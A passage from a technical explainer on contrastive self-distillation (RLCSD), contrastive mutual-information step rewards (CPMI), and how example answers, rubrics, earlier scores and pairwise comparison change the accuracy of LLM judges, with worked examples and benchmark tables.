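In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues compared this signal across two groups of tokens in mathematical solutions. Task tokens were numbers, operators and mathematical symbols, while style tokens included words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", punctuation and paragraph breaks. With a correct reference, the signal's average absolute value was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens.

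When a copy of the model is given a worked solution, it has less need to hesitate, check its work or try a second approach, so words that introduce these become less likely and short, confident phrasing becomes more likely. Pan and colleagues call this privilege-induced style drift, because the solution is privileged information that the model will not have when it solves problems later. They tested four earlier self-distillation methods on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, and in all four the model's solutions became shorter during training.

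The drift can also be visible in what models write. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that trained models wrote phrases such as "the given solution" even when their prompts contained only the question. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), a reference solution lowered token scores even in fully correct attempts, because the signal mixed error correction with disagreement about style.

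### Subtracting the signal from an incorrect reference

RLCSD (reinforcement learning with contrastive on-policy self-distillation) processes each attempt once with a correct reference and again with an incorrect one, then subtracts the second signal from the first. The probability without a reference cancels, which leaves

e_contrast = log P(token | correct reference) − log P(token | incorrect reference)

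where both probabilities also depend on the problem and the earlier tokens. Data sets rarely contain incorrect solutions, so RLCSD uses the model's own failed attempts at the same problem.

Suppose the model is grading a wordier version of the 500 g answer. The correct reference arrives at 450 g, and the incorrect one also assumes 100 g per person. Three tokens might have these values:

| Token | Probability without a reference | With the correct reference | With the incorrect reference | Signal from the correct reference alone | Contrastive signal |
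|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| "100" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| "g" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With the correct reference alone, the harmless "Wait" receives the largest penalty. Its penalty is about the same with the incorrect reference, so the subtraction removes most of it. The penalty for "100" differs between the two references, so "100" now stands out as the suspect token.

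The style effects cancel only if both prompts affect style in the same way, so RLCSD puts both solutions into the same template. The template labels even the incorrect solution "Reference Solution" and its result "Correct final answer". A warning that this solution was wrong would also change the probabilities, and the subtraction could not remove that change.

In the main experiments, the correct references came from the data set and the incorrect ones from the model, so they still differed somewhat in style despite the identical template. The form of the references can matter a lot. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a word puzzle with a similar contrast. When both references included the model's long preliminary reasoning, the reasoning in its new attempts grew from about 6,000 to 12,800 tokens. When they removed the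 preliminary reasoning from both references, the reasoning in new attempts shrank to about 1,200 tokens.

### Choosing the incorrect references

Correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another, but incorrect solutions can go wrong in many different ways. Suppose the incorrect reference in the rice example had doubled the 300 g to 600 g and never mentioned 100 g per person. The token "100" might then have a probability of 0.08 under the incorrect reference and still 0.10 under the correct one. The contrastive signal would be +0.22, which would encourage the mistake.

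RLCSD reduces this risk by averaging the token's probability over four incorrect references. If those probabilities are 0.60, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, their average is 0.20 and the signal is −0.69, which has the right sign. The one reference that contains the same mistake accounts for most of the average. Averaging the logarithms instead would give a signal of only −0.13.

Pan and colleagues measured the problem by averaging the signal over each attempt and checking the sign of the average. For correct attempts, a single random incorrect reference gave the right sign 98.9% of the time. For incorrect attempts, they tested the worst case by having a language model pick the least similar failed attempt as the reference, and the sign was wrong 51% of the time. Averaging over several references reduced this to under 8%, although a single random reference would presumably also have done better than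 the least similar one.

Training with more incorrect references also improved the model's score. Qwen3-8B scored 66.9% on AIME 2025 with one incorrect reference, 68.9% with two and 69.7% with four.

The pool of references must exclude the attempt being graded. If the prompt contains that attempt, the model can predict almost every token by copying, whether the reasoning is right or wrong. For correct attempts, including the attempt raised the share of tokens with a probability above 0.99999 by roughly 30%. It also lowered Qwen3-4B's average score after training by 1.6 percentage points in mathematics and 4.5 in logic.

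### Why the verifier fixes the direction

The contrastive signal can still have the wrong sign, so RLCSD uses it only to adjust the size of GRPO's updates. It first limits extreme values:

r = 0.5 × tanh(e_contrast / 1.3)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so *r* always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. RLCSD treats values of *r* between −0.02 and 0.02 as noise, which leaves about 20–30% of tokens to adjust. It adds *r* to the advantage of each of these tokens but does not let the result cross zero.

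In the example with one correct attempt out of eight, each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38. The token "100" has an *r* of −0.44, so its advantage becomes −0.82. The advantage of "Wait" becomes −0.45, and that of "g" stays at −0.38. A token with a contrastive signal of +2 has an *r* of 0.46, which would make its advantage positive, so RLCSD sets the advantage to zero. Training can remove the penalty on some tokens in a failed attempt, but it never encourages any of them.

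Adjusted tokens are a minority, so RLCSD averages their loss separately from that of the other tokens, which would otherwise dominate the average.

When Pan and colleagues used the contrastive signal directly, without the verifier's advantage, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 78.4% to 75.7% in mathematics and from 68.2% to 62.4% in logic. The mathematics score was barely above the 75.5% measured before training. Baumann and colleagues obtained steady gains without GRPO's advantage, so the signal can sometimes work alone, but they still needed verified outcomes to sort solutions into correct and incorrect references.

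### Benchmark results

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3 at three sizes and Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model from the United States. The mathematics score averages three competition benchmarks. The logic score comes from Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The last column of each table gives the best score from four earlier self-distillation methods, which used only correct references.

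| Mathematics | Before training | GRPO | RLCSD | Best earlier self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 78.6% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 77.3% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 78.3% |

| Logic | Before training | GRPO | RLCSD | Best earlier self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.6% | 53.1% | 60.5% | 52.8% |
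| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% | 63.1% | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.6% | 66.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 56.2% | 61.2% | 66.1% | 61.6% |

RLCSD has the highest average in every row, but its lead over GRPO in mathematics is small and nearly disappears for Olmo-3-7B. The gains in logic are much larger, including on puzzles with more characters than any in training.

A version of RLCSD with only the correct reference isolates the effect of the contrast. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 74.8% in mathematics, slightly below the untrained model, and 61.5% in logic. Adding an incorrect reference to two of the earlier methods helped less, raising scores by 1.0 and 1.4 points in mathematics and by 0.9 and 0.1 points in logic.

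The extra computation is modest, because processing existing text is much faster than writing it. A training step took 892 seconds with RLCSD and 759 with GRPO. RLCSD beat GRPO by less than one percentage point on two tests, one where the model acts in a simulated household and one where it acts in a simulated online shop.

### Whether the signal finds the faulty step

Better benchmark scores don't prove that the signal identifies mistakes. Even the almost perfect signs for correct attempts are weak evidence, because each reference includes its final answer. A solution that ends in 450 g would look more likely beside a reference with the same answer, even if the signal contained nothing useful about the earlier steps.

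In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) compared the signal after marked errors with the signal after sound sentences in the same solution. With only a correct reference, the signal changed little at the errors, and the faulty tokens did not reliably become less likely. The signal did change at the errors when a model first used the same reference to write a critique and the copy was given that critique instead. They argue that finding a mistake requires a search, which a model can carry out in writing but not while processing a finished text. They did not test the contrast with an incorrect reference.

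Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found a similar gap in their audit, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. With the worked solution in the prompt, Qwen3 models solved 41–64% of problems they had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. But when asked whether partial solutions were correct so far, they recognised the incorrect ones as incorrect only 13–26% of the time.

The best evidence that the contrast carries information about individual tokens comes from Baumann and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the token scores within each attempt. This kept the scores' total and spread but broke their link to particular tokens. With shuffling, accuracy on the training puzzles reached 62.2%, compared with 85.5% when each score stayed with its own token.

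*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* describes an ideal case in which such a contrast would measure exactly what a token is worth. Suppose one probability described solutions that will succeed and the other described solutions that will fail. Bayes' rule then gives

log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ] = log-odds of success with the token − log-odds of success before it

If writing "75" raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the contrastive signal is log 4, or 1.39. But a prompt with one correct solution makes text resembling that solution more likely, rather than all text that leads to success, so a valid alternative method could receive a low score.

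The same paper tested a contrast between helpful and misleading explanations that another model wrote for each attempt. The resulting score separated correct from incorrect AIME solutions no better than chance. Adding it to the verifier's reward during training gave 24–34% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone. The setup broke RLCSD's rule that the two references should match, because the helpful explanations hid some numbers while the misleading ones stated theirs. A separate judge with the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the material did contain the needed information.

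### Measuring what a step does to the final answer

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) introduces contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), which measures how a step changes the probability of the final answer, whereas RLCSD measures how a reference changes the probability of a token. CPMI produces labels for training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

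The usual automatic labels come from Monte Carlo estimation. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct endings becomes the step's score. This is expensive because the model must write many solutions for every step. CPMI only needs to compute the probabilities of a few short answers. For a question *q*, a step *s*, the correct answer *A* and *M* incorrect answers *B*₁ to *B*_M, the reward is

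[ log P(A | q, s) − log P(A | q) ] − (1/M) × Σ [ log P(B_m | q, s) − log P(B_m | q) ]

The first bracket measures how far the step moves the model towards the correct answer, and the sum measures how far it moves the model towards the incorrect ones. Suppose the step "300 ÷ 4 = 75 g per person" raises the log-probability of 450 from −3.0 to −1.0 and lowers that of 500 from −2.0 to −2.5. If 500 is the only incorrect answer, the reward is 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. The step "two more people at 100 g each" might raise the log-probability of 450 by 0.4 and that of 500 by 1.2, for a reward of −0.8.

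The faulty step in this example also makes the correct answer more likely, perhaps because it brings the solution closer to stating any number, so the first bracket alone would reward it. Lee and colleagues measured how often a process reward model scored a randomly chosen correct step above an incorrect one. With labels from the first bracket alone, the rate was 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. It was 72.5% with only the incorrect answers and 76.5% with both.

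Lee and colleagues interpret the reward as an approximation of the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This can't be the whole explanation, because the divergence is never negative and their rewards range from about −3 to 3. The derivation treats the correct answer as typical of the model's predictions after the step, which is a poor assumption when the step is misleading.

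Qwen3-8B-Base labelled the steps of 80,000 solutions to school and competition problems, and Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the labels. The table compares CPMI with Monte Carlo estimation from eight completions per step and with process advantage verifiers (PAV), which also measure how each step changes a second model's success rate. ProcessBench tests whether the trained model finds the first wrong step, and PRMBench tests more broadly how well it judges steps. For MATH500, the trained model picked the best of eight solutions.

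| Source of the labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 | Labelling time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% | 100% | 100% |
| PAV | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2% | 117% | 238% |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% | 16% | 2% |
| CPMI with Monte Carlo for the first step | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4% | 30% | 18% |

CPMI cut labelling time by 84% and the number of tokens written by 98% compared with Monte Carlo estimation. Its scores are noisy for the first step, when the final answer is far away, so the last version in the table uses Monte Carlo for that step. A control with random labels for all later steps scored only 18.7 on ProcessBench, so the first step's labels alone do not explain the result. Lee and colleagues used the trained model only to judge and select finished solutions, so their results do not show whether CPMI would also work as a reward in reinforcement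 learning.

### What has to come from outside

Unlike DLMA, RLCSD and CPMI need correct answers. CPMI takes the correct answer to each problem from the data set. RLCSD uses verified answers to sort the model's attempts and set the direction of each update, and its main experiments also used complete worked solutions. The signal is only partly self-generated, because the model supplies the probabilities and most of the incorrect material but not the correct answers.

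RLCSD could take its correct reference from a successful attempt instead of the data set, but the model would have to solve the problem at least once. If all attempts fail, RLCSD discards the problem even when a worked solution is available. CPMI can still label the steps of a failed solution if someone has supplied the right answer.

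## Good and bad example answers in the grading prompt

RLCSD and CPMI need the correct answer to each problem they grade. A scored example, called an anchor, is easier to find because it can come from a different question.

### How an example fixes the meaning of a scale

An instruction to rate answers from 1 to 10 leaves a lot open. One judge might give the 500 g answer to the rice question a 7 because the writing is clear and the addition correct. Another might give it a 2 because the result is wrong. Both would be following the instruction. An example attaches a number to a piece of text and so narrows the choice. A short prompt with a low and a high example might read:

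> Rate the last answer below from 1 to 10. Explain your rating briefly, then give the number.
>
> **Example question:** A shade of green needs 3 litres of yellow paint for every 2 litres of blue. How much yellow goes with 6 litres of blue?
>
> **Example answer:** 7 litres. There are 4 extra litres of blue, so add 4 litres of yellow. **Score: 2**
>
> **Example answer:** 9 litres. Six litres of blue is three times the amount, and 3 × 3 = 9. **Score: 9**
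>
> **Question to grade:** If a recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of rice, how much do 6 people need?
>
> **Answer to grade:** 500 g. Two more people at 100 g each makes 200 g extra, and 300 + 200 = 500.

The paint answers show that an answer with a wrong result loses most of the points on this scale, however tidy its explanation. The low-scoring example also adds where it should multiply, which could help the grader notice a similar mistake in the rice answer. Better grades therefore don't prove that the examples made the scale clearer.

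A rough model helps to separate the possible effects:

score = offset + spread × quality + noise

The offset is how high the judge scores answers overall, the spread is how far apart it scores good and bad answers, and the noise is how much its scores vary between runs. Suppose an example in the grading prompt lowers the offset by 2, so the correct answer, 450 g, drops from 9 to 7 and the wrong answer, 500 g, drops from 7 to 5. The correct answer still scores higher, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate gains nothing. But a developer who accepts every answer that scores at least 6 now rejects the wrong one.

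An example improves a ranking only if it increases the spread of the scores relative to their noise. It can do this, for instance, when scores are saturated, meaning most answers receive the top score. If both rice answers get a 10, an example that lowers scores makes room to separate them.

### Four kinds of example on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether examples improve rankings. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models. The questions cover factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, safety and precise instructions, such as a required format. Each question has four answers, one of them marked as best.

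The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. It rated each answer separately, writing a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. A question counted as correct only if the marked answer scored higher than all the others.

For each question, Lail and Markham drew another question at random from the same category and put one of its answers in the prompt with a score. A good example was the answer marked as best, and a bad example was one of the others. They also tried a good and a bad example together, and an example from a different category. The prompt included the same example for all four answers to a question. The table gives the share of questions the judge got right with one score per answer and with the average of eight. In the last row, the prompt instead included a single sentence about what to look for.

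| Added to the prompt | One score | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good example | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| A good and a bad example | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An example from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| A one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

With a single score, every kind of example helped a little. The largest gain, from a bad example, was 2.1 percentage points, or about 36 questions, which equals the margin of error on the baseline. Lail and Markham suggest that it may be easier to tell an answer apart from a known bad one than to match it to a known good one. That is plausible, but the bad example beat the good one by only 1.4 points, and showing both did worse than showing the bad one alone.

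They also note that an example from another category did as well as a good one from the same category, and conclude that examples clarify the scale in general rather than teach the judge about a subject. But both were only 0.7 points above the baseline, so their equal results are weak evidence for this conclusion.

GPT-5.4, rather than a person, scored each example in a single call, while the benchmark's labels determined which answers counted as good or bad. If GPT-5.4 overrated a bad answer, that answer entered the prompt with a high score. This may have weakened the contrast between good and bad examples, and examples with carefully checked scores might work better.

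Averaging made the examples redundant. With one score per answer, the judge got 28.3% of questions wrong, mostly because it gave two answers the same score (20.4% of questions) rather than preferring the worse one. Averages of eight scores rarely coincide, so the tie rate fell to 4.5%. An example that spreads the scores a little would break some of the same ties, which would explain why the gains from examples and averaging don't add together.

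Averaging two scores per answer raised accuracy to 77.3%, a larger gain than any example produced. Averaging helped even at a sampling temperature of zero, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.1% with eight scores, because the model's output still varied between runs. Eight scores cost about five times as much as one.

The criterion added almost nothing to the cost of grading. For mathematics, it was an instruction to check that the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. With one score per answer, the judge's accuracy on those questions rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. The original prompt lists qualities such as creativity and level of detail, which matter little in a proof. Unlike the examples, the criterion still helped after scores were averaged, by 2.1 points. Adding a bad example to the criterion gave 82.6%, slightly below the criterion alone. Using the criterion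 requires knowing each question's category in advance.

Lail and Markham both work for Composo AI. The judges graded answers from other models, so the experiment doesn't test self-grading. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models in parts of the study, but they tested the examples only on OpenAI's models.

### Examples with human labels

Examples graded by people could in principle do more, because they give the judge a standard it doesn't already have. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) on 29 grading tasks, including rating the quality of summaries, translations and reasoning. For each label on a task's scale, they added one example on which the human raters had agreed.

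Average agreement with people rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B. Some individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, and without that task its average would have fallen slightly. Mixtral's agreement on the factual consistency of summaries fell from 68.8% to 12.0%. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones handle long prompts better.

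A simple correction after grading improved agreement with human labels far more than the examples did. Van den Burg and colleagues used up to 100 human-labeled answers to fit a linear map from the judge's labels to the human ones. In effect, the map replaces each judge label with the human label that most often accompanied it. In a medical safety task, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Claude 3 Sonnet's labels matched the nurse's 5.6% of the time without examples, 8.6% with examples, and 79.9% with the correction and no examples.

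Examples should resolve this kind of misunderstanding, since the judge was using the wrong label consistently. But high agreement after the correction doesn't show that the judge grades well. If people give most answers the same label, a map that always outputs that label will agree with them most of the time. The map also can't separate two answers that the judge labeled the same.

Examples helped small judges more in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, which tested Qwen3 models on the first RewardBench. The judge chose between two answers, and each example was a pair of answers with the correct choice. The table shows the 4B model's average gain across four categories and its computation relative to the plain prompt.

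| Added to the plain prompt | Gain in accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Three example pairs | 3.1 points | 3.7 times |
| Seven example pairs | 4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| A written rubric | 4.9 points | 1.3 times |
| A reference answer from a stronger model | 6.2 points | 1.4 times |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 10.5 points | 1.8 times |

Seven examples raised accuracy by 9.3 points on difficult chat questions and 7.5 on safety, but by only 2.1 on reasoning tasks and not at all on easy chat. This pattern makes sense if examples mainly convey a standard. Examples can show what counts as a proper refusal, which is partly a matter of policy, but solved cases don't help much in checking a new calculation. Even on safety, a rubric was more accurate than the examples (95.3% against 91.7%) and used less than a fifth of the computation.

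### Examples that no longer fit

Examples can also improve agreement with human ratings on one set of answers but fail on the next. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge for short stories whose prompts included stories with human ratings. The researchers tried prompts with 5, 7 and 10 of these examples, drawn from an older set of 97 stories. They then chose the best configuration for each quality, such as empathy or authenticity, and combined them. On the remaining older stories, the combined judge's scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.644. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same stories to choose the configurations.

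They then applied the judge to 60 pairs of new stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length and the other from a model without that training. The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of pairs, while seven human readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. For the pairs written by DeepSeek models, the readers gave the reasoning model only 42.9% of their votes, but the judge still scored its story higher in 95% of them.

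The readers agreed barely more often than chance, so their votes are not a firm standard of quality, but they do show that the judge's near-unanimity was unwarranted. The older set included stories by people and by much weaker models, and these differed widely in quality. The new stories were much closer in quality, and the judge's scores seem to have depended on surface features. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher on most qualities, and the correlation between sentence length and the engagement score was −0.70. Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because it hardly differed within the DeepSeek pairs.

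### Longer prompts and stricter judges

Accuracy alone can hide how examples affect a judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten current models grade 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to very difficult questions. The judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They could see the verified solution, so they mostly had to compare the answer with it.

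The researchers used three prompts. The base prompt contained only a minimal instruction. The short in-context prompt added more detailed instructions and four examples. The long one had 14 worked examples, a list of principles and a step-by-step procedure. Two of its examples show different answers to the same question, which asks for the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 29. One answer reaches the correct 25 with sound working, and the other gives the wrong number, 21, with no working.

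Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. A judge that accepts a wrong answer in eight of its ten errors has a leniency of 80%. Leniency doesn't depend on the total number of errors. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, so readers can calculate the last two columns of the table from the accuracy and the leniency.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
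|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with 4 examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with 14 examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt made judges stricter but hardly changed their accuracy. Most of the drop in leniency came from new mistakes. Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt prevented 81 false acceptances but caused 150 false rejections. Leniency fell for nine of the ten models, with the largest drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 82.6% to 28.9%.

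The examples may not be responsible. A principle in the long prompt requires the judge to reject an answer that contains a critical error even if its final result looks plausible, and this rule alone could produce more rejections. The standard of correctness also depended partly on the judges. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on a case, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They settled only the other 47 cases by hand.

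The same study found a clearer benefit when judges rated the toxicity of sentences. The examples were sentences that people had rated with little disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average distance from the human rating was 0.68 with the base prompt, 0.64 with three examples and 0.50 with the long prompt. For sentiment, where human raters agreed more, the distance only fell from 0.39 to 0.36. The prompts helped most with a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity too high, probably because zero reads as "neutral" instead of "halfway", a confusion that anchors are meant to clear up.

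### When an earlier score becomes the anchor

The sensitivity that makes examples useful can also let a judge be swayed by numbers it should ignore. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%, so the number anchored their guesses even though it gave no information about the answer.

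Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in eight models. They prepared 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges rated every text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

The judge rated the same texts under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. With 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature, the experiment produced 185,271 valid ratings.

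The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's *d* divides the change in the average score by the typical spread of the scores, so a large value means the change is large relative to that spread.

| Model | Change in average score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
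| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, although the shift was tiny for two of them. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose rise in acceptance is within the margin of error. Larger models were affected too, and the largest shifts in points came from two commercial systems. Ratings of code fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. The averages for these 20 texts are precise because there are so many ratings, but 20 texts are a small sample of what judges grade.

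Acceptance can change a lot even when scores change little, because many scores lie close to the pass mark. The offset in the rough model has this effect. On RewardBench 2, all four answers shared an example, so any common shift cancelled out. An earlier score, such as one that a revision loop keeps in the prompt, applies to only one answer, so its effect doesn't cancel when that answer is compared with a new one.

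The shift may not be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 without extra information, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when given an earlier score. The probability of the digit "4" rose from 7% to almost 100%, and an earlier score of 1.0 had practically the same effect as one of 3.9, so the earlier failure itself seems to have mattered more than the number. On a summarisation task, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

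All earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would raise the ratings. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the score wasn't the only change. The judges weren't told that the score was random, and a human examiner might also look more critically at work that had just failed.

### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summarisation task with GPT-4.1. One prompt required an analysis of each criterion before the score, and the other told the judge to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. Neither reduced the shift, which was −0.43 with the ordinary prompt, −0.63 with the analysis and −0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the rating, but ratings were still lower whenever an earlier score was present.

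The warning was more successful on real data from a system that checks advertising messages against rules. A small classifier had sorted 441 messages into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again. Of the 222 messages the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it wasn't shown the classifier's label and 11.3% when it was.

The researchers deliberately attached a wrong label to each of the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt and from 68.0% to 62.6% with the step-by-step analysis. With the warning, it stayed at 74.4%, although GPT-4.1 still adopted the wrong label for 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly without that label, compared with 17 of 167 with the ordinary prompt.

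These figures measure only the harm from old labels, because every old label in the experiment was wrong. In practice, the classifier had been right about half the time, and a correct label might have prevented some of GPT-4.1's own errors. The safest remedy is to leave the old score out, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend wherever the judge doesn't need it.

### What to test before adding examples

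An anchor is informative if its score reflects the quality of the text beside it by the intended grading standard, as with a carefully marked exam answer. It is arbitrary if the same number could have appeared beside any text, as with a random earlier score. An example scored by the judge itself is in between, because it can make the judge more consistent but also repeats the judge's mistakes.

A lower average score is not evidence that an anchor is informative, since an uninformative anchor can also lower scores. A grader can test an anchor by changing the example's number and keeping its text the same. If the new grades follow the number but agree no better with human labels when the number is right, the example is only shifting the grades up or down. A control prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place would show how much of the change comes from the presence of any number. Kapetanovic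 and colleagues say their own experiment lacked this control.

What to measure depends on how the grades will be used. For choosing the best of several answers, the relevant measure is how often the best one wins, including ties. For accepting or rejecting answers, false acceptances and false rejections need separate counts, since the long prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study changed both while accuracy stayed almost the same. The test answers should come from the system that the judge will grade, and none of them should appear in the prompt. Otherwise the examples may work on old material but fail on new material, as they did with the short stories.

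A test of example answers should also include the alternatives. On RewardBench 2, a one-sentence criterion and a second score per answer each raised accuracy more than an example did, and neither requires anyone to find and mark suitable answers. A test with 100 questions is too small to detect the 2-point gain from the best example, because its margin of error is about 9 percentage points at an accuracy of around 72%. Comparing prompts on the same questions narrows the margin, but detecting a gain of that size would still take many hundreds of labelled answers.

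## Scoring an answer alone or beside its alternatives

A rival answer to the same question can show where the answer being graded goes wrong, which a scored example from another question doesn't do. The 100 g per person in the 500 g answer stands out when the judge sees it beside the 450 g answer. The judge can then choose between the two without deciding whether a fluent answer with one false step deserves a 3 or a 6.

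A comparison also cancels any offset that raises or lowers both answers' scores equally. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shift with the language of the answer, while the order of better and worse answers stays nearly the same. A Qwen judge scored the better chat answer at least as high as the worse one in 93.0% of English pairs, 91.0% of Russian pairs and 93.6% of Italian pairs. Comparing answers within one language would therefore avoid the uneven standard that a fixed pass mark would set across languages.

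### The same answers, alone and side by side

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell when an assistant properly uses what it knows about a user. In one scenario, a user insists on a fully online college course, but later gets regular working hours and accepts a hybrid one. The right response recommends hybrid courses, while the faulty one still considers only online courses. The benchmark has 403 such pairs, written to match in accuracy, completeness and style.

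Five models rated the right and faulty responses in each pair separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. The right response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the faulty response scored higher in about 1%. When the models saw both responses and had to choose, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time.

The size of this improvement depends on how one counts ties. Settling each tie with a coin flip would raise the pointwise figure from 63.0% to about 81% and reduce the advantage of direct comparison to 8 percentage points. Direct comparison chose wrongly in 11% of cases, so a developer who would rather get no verdict than a wrong one might prefer the separate scores.

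Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues argue that a judge's success at comparing responses doesn't show that it can assess one on its own. An assistant normally gives one response, without a matched alternative to reveal what is missing. In their main test, judges labelled single responses as right, as underusing the user's history, or as overusing it. Kimi K2.5, which recognised more errors than the other models with published results, caught 66.5% of faulty responses but also flagged 24.6% of the right ones. The judges also labelled 26.6% of the responses that underused relevant history as overusing it. A pairwise test can't detect this confusion, because a judge can choose the better response without knowing what is wrong with the other.

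### When every answer gets full marks

Ties are especially harmful in training methods that learn from score differences within a group. Suppose a judge scores four answers to the rice question, first one at a time and then together. Each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group's average, as in GRPO.

| Answer | Score alone | Advantage | Score beside the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
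| 450 g, with correct working | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 450 g, without working | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 500 g, from 100 g per person | 10 | 0 | 3 | −0.97 |
| 600 g, from doubling the recipe | 10 | 0 | 3 | −0.97 |

If all four answers score 10, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing even though half of them are wrong. This is called score saturation. A little noise can make this worse. If one answer gets a 9 by chance, its advantage is −1.73 and the others each get 0.58, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the one-point difference.

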